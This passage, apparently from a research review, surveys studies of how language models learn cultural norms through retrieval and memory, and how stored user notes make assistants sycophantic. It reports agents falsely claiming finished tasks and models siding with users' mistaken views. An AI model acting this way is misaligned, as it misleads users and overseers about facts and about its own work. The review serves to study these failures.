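The usual measure of closeness is again a cosine, here between the vectors of a query q and a passage p:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Supplying cultural context at the time of use works very well when the store contains the answer. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, built a store from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles. Giving a small Qwen model the five best passages for each question about Latin American culture raised its accuracy from 60% to 93%. But the questions came from the same articles, so the store always contained the answer.

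The passages and question took up about 2,800 tokens on average. Condensing the articles into short statements of fact cut the input to 875 tokens, and accuracy was still 90%.

Norms are harder to find than facts. A question about a football club and the passage that answers it usually both contain the club's name. A question about manners tends to be a story with incidental details, while the relevant norm is a short general rule that may share few words with it. In the birthday present example, a passage about party food could easily rank above the rule about gifts.

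Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, tried to fix this by having a language model rewrite both the stories and the rules in one format, a situation followed by a behaviour. On 1,818 stories from NormAd, the test of social norms mentioned earlier, the ordinary method ranked the right rule first 21% of the time and in the top ten 71% of the time. The new format raised these figures to 30% and 91%.

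Qwen2.5 7B got most of the benefit of the right rule from the top result of the ordinary search, even though that result was usually a different rule. It judged 78.8% of the stories correctly with no rule, 90.3% with the top search result, and 95.3% with the right rule. A related rule probably often leads to the same verdict. Adding more rules did not help, and accuracy fell to 88.4% with ten.

### A purpose-built library or the whole web?

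Someone also has to decide what goes into the store. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared Google search with a knowledge base built from four cultural datasets. The knowledge base was tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, but search was available only for Gemini.

On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% on its own, 62.9% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74.2% with search. For example, one question was about the country's most popular sports team, and the options were "coffee", "lg twins", "persepolis" and "real madrid". Gemini chose Real Madrid on its own, but with search it chose the correct answer, "coffee", which refers to the sports club Ethiopian Coffee. Gemini also did best with search on NormAd.

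The knowledge base had thin coverage. It contained nothing about the Ethiopian club, and about a quarter of the entries in one of its sources concerned the United States. The retriever also often found passages that matched the country but not the situation, or the situation but not the country. Having the model discard irrelevant passages before answering helped a little.

Search had a different weakness, which was stereotyping. One test of about 4,600 questions asked the model for a person's nationality based on a trait, such as being "a fighter", and the only correct response was that it was unsure. Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with search than without it. Web pages repeat stereotypes, and a model may treat the ones it retrieves as evidence.

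Both methods also failed to measurably improve open-ended writing. The researchers asked Gemini for stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed they were on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings did not differ significantly between Gemini alone, Gemini with the knowledge base and Gemini with search. This was partly because Gemini with search sometimes summarised a topic instead of telling a story, which lowered its scores. Still, the result suggests that knowing facts about a culture is different from writing like someone who has lived in it. The models are old, and a current one might make better use of what it finds.

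### The same norms in the prompt or in the weights

Most studies test either context or training, and few test both with the same information. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, did so for 18 countries. For each country, they gave a model the most common answers to 65 World Values Survey questions and had it write these up as norms, for example that most Americans believe in life after death. They then used the norms both as context and for training.

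In the first, they put the relevant norms in the prompt. In the second, they showed the model the norm and had it reason to each country's most common answer, then trained it to reproduce that reasoning without the norm. Afterward, they used preference training to reward reasoning that reached the right answer. The scores measure how closely the model's answers matched the most common ones on other survey questions, with 100 as a perfect match.

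| Model | Unchanged | Norms in the prompt | Trained on survey answers only | Trained on reasoning with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 61.22 | 61.66 | 62.48 | – |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.13 | 65.80 | 64.91 | – |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 65.55 | 68.24 | 66.20 | 66.90 |

Putting cultural norms in the prompt raised the largest model's score by 2.69 points, twice the gain from training the same norms into its weights. For the smallest model, ordinary fine-tuning worked better than putting norms in the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning ability, but a version of the 14B model without special training in reasoning scored even higher when given the norms, at 68.86, so general capability may matter more.

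All the gains are small, and the training used little data, so a larger training run might reverse the order. The scoring is also biased towards majorities, as described in the previous section. When the researchers based the norms on the full ranking of answers rather than only the top answer, the 14B model's gain shrank from 2.69 points to 0.39.

### What context can and cannot replace

When the knowledge is explicit and the model is capable, supplying context can work at least as well as light fine-tuning. It also avoids side effects such as the loss in mathematics that Sahu and colleagues measured. A developer can correct a stored sentence within minutes. An outsider can also read the sentence and check where it came from, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

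But the system has to identify which culture applies. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models conversations with small clues, such as a French shop or phone number, and then asked for a measurement, such as the temperature in a picture. With two clues, the models could identify the user's country almost perfectly, yet they often answered in the wrong units. Prompting them to work out the user's background before answering largely fixed this in the bigger models. Units are an easy case because each country has a standard, while a French phone number reveals much less about how its owner thinks a guest should behave.

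*CoCoA* (2026) reports that cultural prompts push models towards local answers even in sentences that give no reason to prefer them, so applying such a prompt to everything is not a solution.

Models also rely too readily on the context they receive. In the CultureLens experiments, the researchers named the country but supplied a false norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of advice that fitted the real norm dropped to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, lower than with no context at all. The models still had the correct information. When the researchers blocked Llama's access to the false sentence inside the network, its share rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as without the sentence.

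Fine-tuning on examples with false norms raised the resistance rate to between 85% and 93%, so training can make context safer to use. It may also make a model harder to keep current, because a norm that changed after the training cutoff contradicts what the model learned, just as a false norm does. A model trained to reject such contradictions might also reject the update.

Many norms never reach a store. Poulenard and colleagues found 1,306 Wikipedia articles on Latin American music but only 140 on crafts, and they note that Wikipedia under-represents traditions that people pass on by word of mouth or practice. Guo and colleagues found that the wider web covers everyday norms little better. Written sources also go out of date, and naming the year in the prompt does not correct a model's outdated knowledge. A store stays current only if someone keeps revising it or the system records what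 it learns from its users.

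## Can a model learn local norms by remembering its interactions?

People who join a new workplace learn many of its norms without being told. When a colleague goes quiet after a newcomer's remark, for example, the newcomer works out what was wrong and avoids it next time. A language model with an external memory might do the same by writing down a lesson after each encounter and reading it before the next similar one. Its weights stay fixed, so this doesn't risk catastrophic forgetting.

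Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this idea, and their results seem to conflict. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) found that a simple memory helped every model tested. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with only a memory of past discussions largely failed to follow its group's rules.

### One lesson, from the meeting to the memory and back

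Take a model that plays a sales representative and wants a second meeting with a Japanese buyer. In the first meeting it holds out its business card with one hand and slips the buyer's card into a pocket. The buyer turns cool and says that the company has no time this quarter. A memory of the kind that Liu, Reichart and Korhonen built would handle this in five steps:

1. Record the session. The system keeps the transcript, a description of the setting and a score for the model's behaviour.
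2. Extract a lesson. The model rereads the transcript and moves from what happened to why it mattered, and then to a general rule. If the score fell, the model has to name the expectation it broke. A good lesson here would be to present business cards with both hands and read the other person's card before putting it away.
3. Store the lesson. The system saves the rule together with the setting.
4. Retrieve it. Before a meeting with a supplier in Osaka, the system compares the new setting with the stored ones and copies the rules from the closest matches into the model's instructions.
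5. Revise it. After that meeting, the model keeps the rule, refines it or replaces it.

The lesson is hard to extract because one cool reply can have several explanations. The buyer may have minded the card, the price or the hurry. Even if the model picks the card, it may write a rule that is too narrow, covering only this buyer, or too broad, covering every object handed over in any country. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, a study of robots that learn unstated local rules, call this the reach of a correction. In their example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says "Not there." The person could be objecting because the glass is near the laptop or because it is near the edge, and the robot can't tell which from a single correction.

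### Practice meetings in five cultures

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen used Gemini 3.7 Flash to write 1,264 scenarios around norms from two existing collections. The scenarios are set in China (114), France (216), Japan (359), New Zealand (333) and Saudi Arabia (242). People from the five cultures rated a sample of 100 and judged 96% of them plausible and 90% free of stereotyping.

In one scenario, the learner manages an orchard in New Zealand and wants a long-term freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director who jokes often but expects practical figures. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, plays Stacey. Its instructions contain the local norms, such as being direct about expectations and not reopening a deal after both sides have agreed. It must refuse the contract unless the learner shows all of them, and it must not explain the refusal.

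The conversation lasts at most four turns. Gemma 4 31B then judges the transcript against a checklist of the norms. The score is 1 if the learner showed every norm, 0 if it left something out, and −1 if it broke a local expectation. An average of 0.34 could come from 50 conversations in which 26 scored 1, 15 scored 0 and 9 scored −1.

The learners were six open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table shows their average scores without memory, with a sentence of reasoning about the situation and its norms before each remark, and with two kinds of memory. The memory figures cover the second and third passes.

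| Model | No memory | Reasoning before each remark | Memory updated every turn | Memory updated after each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

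Memory updated after each session gave the best score for all six models, with gains of 0.10 to 0.22 over no memory. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, also improved, from 0.18 to 0.31. Some of the gain came without repetition, since Gemma 4 E4B already scored 0.19 on its first pass with session memory, perhaps because it could use lessons from earlier scenarios in that pass. Both Llama models stayed below zero, so even with memory they broke local expectations more often than they met all of them.

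The models did best in New Zealand and worst in China and Japan. Without memory, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.33 in New Zealand and −0.05 in Japan. Session memory raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.23, narrowing the gap from 0.38 to 0.28. Memory also helped when the characters spoke Chinese, French, Japanese or Arabic. In those languages, the average score rose from 0.12 to 0.33 for Gemma 4 E4B and from −0.15 to −0.06 for Qwen3 8B.

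### After every turn or after the session?

With turn-by-turn memory, the learner checks every remark for clues about what the other person believes, wants and intends. It stores the beliefs and wants for later meetings and uses them as a stand-in for the norms. On the first pass, the Gemma and Qwen models scored higher with this memory than with session memory, though the difference was only 0.01 for two of these four models. After that, only Qwen3 4B improved significantly. The Llama models did worse with turn-by-turn memory than with no memory.

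Liu, Reichart and Korhonen suggest that frequent updates amplify noise. A buyer who glances at his watch after the second remark may be bored, late or offended, and a model that draws a conclusion then will often be wrong. The mistake affects the rest of the meeting, and later ones if the model stores it. By the end of the meeting, the model knows the outcome and can use the whole transcript to explain it.

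However, the comparison does not isolate timing, because one memory stores guesses about a particular person and the other stores general rules. A guess that one buyer wants a lower price is of little use with the next buyer, no matter when the model writes it down. A fairer test would compare a model that writes general rules after every turn with one that writes them once at the end.

### Do the lessons carry over to new situations?

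On the second and third passes, retrieval always returned the learner's notes on the same scenario and a similar one. To test whether the lessons generalized, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen gave two models their stored norms and tested them on new scenarios. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.12 higher than without memory, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.06 higher, with no improvement in the Saudi scenarios. Their gains on repeated scenarios were 0.21 and 0.18, so much of the benefit seems to depend on repeating the same scenario.

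Extra practice added little. Gemma 4 E4B's score rose from 0.21 to 0.35 over five passes, but its average over passes two to five was about 0.33.

To check whether the notes simply reminded the models of norms they knew from training, the researchers took 15 norms, reversed parts of them and removed every sign of a culture. For example, a norm of paying respect to seniors became one of paying respect to children. Gemma 4 E4B's average rose from −0.42 without memory to −0.03 with it. This gain was larger than in the main experiment, and knowledge of the original norms would more likely have misled the model than helped it. But the test had only 15 scenarios, and the improvement from one pass to the next was not statistically significant. A score just below zero also means that the model broke expectations about as often as it met all of them.

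The learners had better feedback than most newcomers get. The judge scored them against a list of correct norms, and although they never saw the list, they could tell from the score whether their manners had been the problem. When a real buyer declines a second meeting, the newcomer may not know whether the problem was manners or price. The scores seem fairly reliable. Human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of 60 judgements, and a separate check found that the local character had given a norm away in about 8% of a sample of successful conversations.

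Writing a good rule also did not guarantee that a model would follow it. Within the Gemma and Qwen families, larger and smaller models wrote rules that matched the real norms about equally well, yet with session memory Gemma 4 E4B scored twice as high as the smaller Gemma model. The rules were often close but not exact. In one Japanese scenario, the real norm was for the host to greet everyone with a short speech before turning to business. Gemma 4 E4B wrote that a guest should respect the host's pace and not rush to take the initiative. This advice would probably keep a guest out of trouble, but it leaves out the speech.

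### A group that answers with silence

Wynn and colleagues study normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a community enforces and to follow them. A model that already knows a norm can follow it without this ability, so they used 48 arbitrary rules that a model was unlikely to have learned in training. One rule requires a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, another sets a 30-word limit, and a third replaces "and" with the made-up word "drendal".

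The newcomer, Gemma 3 4B, joins two GPT-5 nano agents discussing difficult exam questions. If its message follows the hidden rule, the others share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." Wynn and colleagues chose this sanction because people also tend to enforce norms through silence and avoidance, without naming the offence. Each run has 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more as the run goes on.

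The memory-only agent had records of its last ten discussions in its prompt. It still rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

The researchers then added a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the group sees it. They built four versions:

- Direct Edit gives a model several transcripts and has it rewrite the draft to match them, without stating any rule.
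- Infer + Edit has the model describe the rule in one or two sentences, and then rewrite the draft to fit.
- Contrastive compares the group's own messages with newcomer messages that drew a refusal, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member of the group believes the rule to be and how strongly that member enforces it, and uses this to revise the newcomer's own guess.

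These modules raised rule-following considerably but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, with about 61% of messages following the rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a model describes the rule wrongly, every later edit repeats the error.

Agents followed rules that required a symbol or fixed phrase about 61% of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17% of the time. Compliance also varied between equally difficult rules. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when required to, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Such a large difference between two equivalent rules suggests that the model was picking up patterns of text, some of which it happened to learn more easily than others.

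### Copying the habits along with the rule

Real groups also have habits that nobody enforces. One member may write in lower case and another may overuse exclamation marks, but a newcomer who wants to fit in doesn't need to copy either. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members such habits and counted how often the newcomer picked them up. Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions "over-imitation".

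Models that followed the real rule better also copied more of the irrelevant habits. In one group, the only enforced rule was to include the lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this rule, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The modules that tracked sanctions copied somewhat less than the others, but still a good deal.

Copying every habit of the group is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, because the message will usually include the required habit. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Instead, both accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module, and by more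 than half for Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest.

Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on preschool children, who copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The children were doing quite different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But a model that copies everything could do harm in a workplace, for example by treating one manager's rudeness as the way everyone should talk.

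### Why did memory help in one study and fail in the other?

The two experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, session memory | Wynn and colleagues, memory-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Real ones, which the model may know from training | Arbitrary ones, such as a required emoji |
| Feedback | A refusal in character and a score from a judge | "No response." |
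| Use of the record | The model reviews each session and writes general rules | The prompt contains past discussions as they happened |
| What the model gets back | Rules from the same scenario and a similar one | The last ten discussions, about other questions |

The third difference may matter most. In their review prompt, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen explain what a cultural norm is and ask the model to find the one behind the exchange. The memory-only agent's prompt doesn't mention norms. It encourages reasoned debate and includes an instruction to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if the others are unwilling to talk. An agent with those instructions could easily mistake silence for reluctance and try to be more persuasive when it only needed to use an emoji. The memory-only agent's failure is therefore weaker evidence against memory than it first appears.

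The successful methods all have a separate step for bringing the model's behaviour into line with the group's. Putting the lesson into words cannot fully explain their success, because Direct Edit did best of the four modules without stating a rule.

Feedback and the model's familiarity with a norm probably matter too. After a low score for manners, a model can look for a mistake in its manners, but silence could mean almost anything. A model that has read about business cards needs only a hint to recall the custom, whereas nothing in its training would lead it to "drendal". The results with reversed norms suggest that memory can also help with unfamiliar rules, although those rules still concerned respect and politeness, where a model knows what sort of thing to look for.

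Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could do so by giving Wynn and colleagues' newcomer the review prompt, or by removing the score from Liu, Reichart and Korhonen's meetings and leaving only the refusal.

### Stronger models and visible sanctions

Most of the learners in both studies were small models, but *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the strongest models available in mid-2026 on 50 arbitrary norms. The tests take place in a simulation where characters move around places such as a café or a clothing store. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden rule might forbid one of the exits or require people to queue in a zigzag. When a character breaks the rule, everyone sees a red X appear on them.

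The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. It records the violations it sees, and at each step it writes down its current guess at the rule. The researchers then freeze the guess and start new rounds. A round counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its task without a violation.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. None of the four small open models exceeded 4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so the main difficulty was finding the rule, not following it. Human participants reached 88%, but this figure uses the best performance on each rule, so it overstates how well an average person would do. Models could usually apply a learned rule in a new place, where Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of rounds.

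The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their guesses improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all from watching people behave correctly. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that characters must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but it changed its guess only when it received a red X itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes. A model that learned only from its own violations would repeatedly offend people in a real community before it learned their norms.

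*NormGym* also qualifies the finding on over-imitation. The researchers took the eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and it still followed six of the eight rules perfectly. Although it had already mastered these rules, and a red X identifies an offence far more clearly than silence does, the result suggests that a stronger model with clear feedback can tell a rule from a habit.

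Training might improve a model's general ability to learn norms, instead of teaching it the norms one by one. Li, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train a 4-billion-parameter model on some of the rules and tested it on others of the same type. The best version, which had practised both choosing permitted actions and judging other characters' actions, went from 0% to 13.7%, but it became no better at learning from what others did.

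### What happens when the norm changes?

In all three studies, software simulates the community, no learner stays in it for months, and the norms never change. A memory that works under those conditions may still fail in a real community, because stored lessons can go out of date just as a training corpus does.

*CRAFT* comes closest to testing what happens when norms change. Its simulated robots have to learn where objects may go from yes-or-no feedback, and in some runs the rule changes halfway through without notice. The researchers' own method relies on memory when a situation is nearly identical to an earlier one, and otherwise combines memory with general rules. In one experiment, it earned 1 point for each acceptable action and lost 1 for each unacceptable one. In runs where situations often recurred, it averaged 0.70 points per job under a fixed rule but only 0.37 after a change.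 A system always given the current rule would have scored 0.86 under the fixed rule and 0.89 after the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that their method kept using memories from before the change. They tried deleting an old approval whenever the same action was rejected in the same circumstances, but this closed only about 5% of the gap.

In a smaller test, a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did better after rule changes. It had a store of past examples and a set of written rules that it could edit. It acceptably completed 23 of the 30 jobs after a change (77%) and 71 of the other 90 (79%), while the success rate of the researchers' own method fell from 83% to 70%. These figures come from only three runs with a change, and some actions were acceptable under both the old rule and the new one, so a robot could succeed without detecting the change. The rules were also requirements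 for a single site, and no group of people upheld them or disagreed about them.

Out-of-date experience can be worse than none. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on software tools whose conventions changed without notice. For example, priority 1 went from highest to lowest. When the documentation did not explain the convention, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded only 23% of the time. This last group repeated what had worked before and usually reported that the task was done. Out-of-date experience lowered success whether it was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script.

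More experience made the problem worse. In a version of the test with full documentation, the success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Having the agents check the result of each action raised it to 91%, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

A model can check a calendar to see whether it saved an event, but it has no equally simple way to check a norm. A host who no longer cares about business cards, or has begun to find the ceremony old-fashioned, may still accept the card politely and say nothing. The model would then treat the meeting as further evidence for its old rule. It might also overlook the younger colleagues at the table who exchange contacts by phone, since the models in *NormGym* learned so little from watching others.

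Some evidence suggests that agents with a memory can change their conventions when others insist on different ones. In the naming game, pairs of agents try to settle on the same word for something. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that small committed minorities overturned established conventions in groups of language-model agents, as they do in experiments with people. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a way to measure how large such a minority must be. Every ordinary agent starts with a memory full of successful uses of one word, while a fixed share of agents always use another. The measure is the smallest share that converts the population in at least half of 200 runs.

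Cultural memory could be tested in a similar way. A model could first learn the business-card norm over many meetings, and then a growing share of its partners would stop observing it. The researchers could count how many meetings it takes for the model to change its stored rule, and check whether it detects that some partners still expect the old one. The model could also ask each partner which norm they expect, but a memory that records whatever people say about themselves might make it sycophantic.

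## What goes wrong when a model stores its users' beliefs?

The memories described so far record how other people react to a model. A personal assistant's memory mostly records information about its user, such as their job, diet, plans and opinions. This can make the assistant more useful but also more sycophantic, meaning it agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement.

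### From a conversation to a note

A personal assistant's notes are usually short statements, such as "The user is vegetarian", that a language model extracts from conversations. In later conversations, the system often gives the model a note without the exchange it came from.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a new version in *Dreaming*, which acknowledges that saved notes tend to go out of date. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, now draws on many past conversations and revises what ChatGPT remembers. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

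According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves some things out. A list of sources may appear below an answer, but it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

### How a note gets into the wrong answer

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right. The user recommends a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving, and the assistant notes this preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method. The assistant still tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

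The note might be useful if the user asked about their own attic, but it is a poor basis for advice to someone else. Even an accurate and relevant note can mislead a model. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding only such notes to a set of test questions reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without a note, 19.4% became wrong, and all of these changed in the direction of the note.

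*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two kinds of failure. In cross-domain leakage, a stored note about one part of a user's life affects an answer about another, where it is irrelevant. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored note about the user's beliefs or identity leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy.

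These are not everyday failure rates. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if even one of three answers was bad. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three is

1 − (1 − p)³

A p of 0.22 gives 0.53, so the typical model may have leaked irrelevant notes in as few as 22% of its individual answers. The same calculation gives 72% for sycophancy, which is still very high.

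### Is the conversation or the note to blame?

A user's opinions could sway a model even without a memory, just by appearing earlier in the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MIST to separate this effect from that of memory. It uses 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, a language model plays a user who holds a plausible misconception, or a norm that would justify the wrong choice, and discusses it with an assistant. The tested model then answers the question with no context, with the full conversation, or with notes that a commercial memory system made from it.

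The sycophancy rate is the share of questions the model first answered correctly, without context, but then answered with the user's wrong option. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model receives with the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
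| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The first row isn't zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral dilemmas correctly without context. About 11 of those answers changed to the user's wrong answer when the model had the full conversation, and about 78 did when it had Mem0's notes. All five models in the study became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 40%, is therefore in percentage points.

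Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the note-taking, which tends to record the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view and 42.1% when it had argued against it. With Zep, whose notes seem to preserve more of the assistant's side, the corresponding rates were 24.8% and 15.7%. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism during the conversation.

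When the researchers replaced the notes with summaries, the summaries caused only 57% as much sycophancy on moral dilemmas, and their length made no consistent difference, so shortness alone is not the problem. Part of the effect also comes from how the system presents the information. The full conversation led to a sycophancy rate of 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% when the prompt presented it as memories. A model may treat a statement as more reliable when the prompt describes it as a memory.

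MIST's conversations are artificial, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with real users. For the study, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

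| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

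The profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from for three of the five models, but not for Llama or GPT 5.1. The prompt that contained the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

### When the assistant decides what to save

Mao and colleagues studied agents that choose what to save in their notes. Their benchmark, PASB, has 1,600 tasks, which they ran on 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, the user makes a claim during a five-turn conversation. The researchers then delete the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim can affect the answers only through a note the agent saved. Another model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures, such as whether it sides with the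 claim or treats it as fact. A run fails on a measure if any of its three answers scores 3 or more, and the overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates on the four measures.

The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is well above zero because an answer can agree by chance with a claim the model has never seen. Saving the claim therefore appears to raise the failure rate by 32.5 percentage points. Agents may have been more likely to save claims they would have agreed with anyway, which would exaggerate this effect. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the difference to 28.4 points.

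Agents also changed claims as they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference or a fact. In 25.0%, the note did not show that the claim came from the user.

Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But for the newest models from four developers, a saved claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

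### What the remedies cost

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. They also used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations to check whether each change made Mem0 worse at recalling useful information.

| Method | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Correct answers on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| A warning that notes may contain opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
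| Notes on the assistant's remarks as well as the user's | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of the conversation in place of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries slightly improved recall and reduced sycophancy the most, although the sycophancy rate was still about twice the rate with the full conversation. They may work less well over several years, because the researchers' version has no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one that contradicts it. With the second change, the notes often recorded the assistant's correction as one of the user's own beliefs, so the user appeared to hold two conflicting views.

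Filtering out notes before they reach the model can reduce memory's usefulness far more. Pulipaka and colleagues let through only notes whose vectors were similar enough to the question's. The strictest setting they report cut sycophancy from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. When another language model chose the notes instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy barely changed.

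Telling a model to be careful has a similar drawback. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when notes conflicted with evidence, but lowered its performance on tasks that called for personalisation by 13 to 21 percentage points. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer usually made the results worse.

The timing of a correction matters too. In MIST, a user who backed down during the original conversation removed most of the effect, because the system hadn't yet made its notes. In PASB, the user took the claim back after the agent had saved it. With MiniMax-M3 running in Hermes-Agent, the retraction lowered the failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.6% on questions in the same subject area. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it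 to 27.8%. A strong instruction not to save the claim also brought failures down to about the level of runs with no saved claim. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful personalisation these remedies removed.

Ning and colleagues propose deciding how to use each note after the system has retrieved it. Their method, MemAdapter, generates hypothetical tasks in which a note might come up and determines what the note could reasonably support in each. It then sets limits for the current question and checks the answer against them. For example, if a user is a cardiologist, the model may use more technical language, but it should not choose a treatment because the user prefers it. The researchers report improvements on three benchmarks, though the method adds several steps to each answer.

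### Privacy and planted notes

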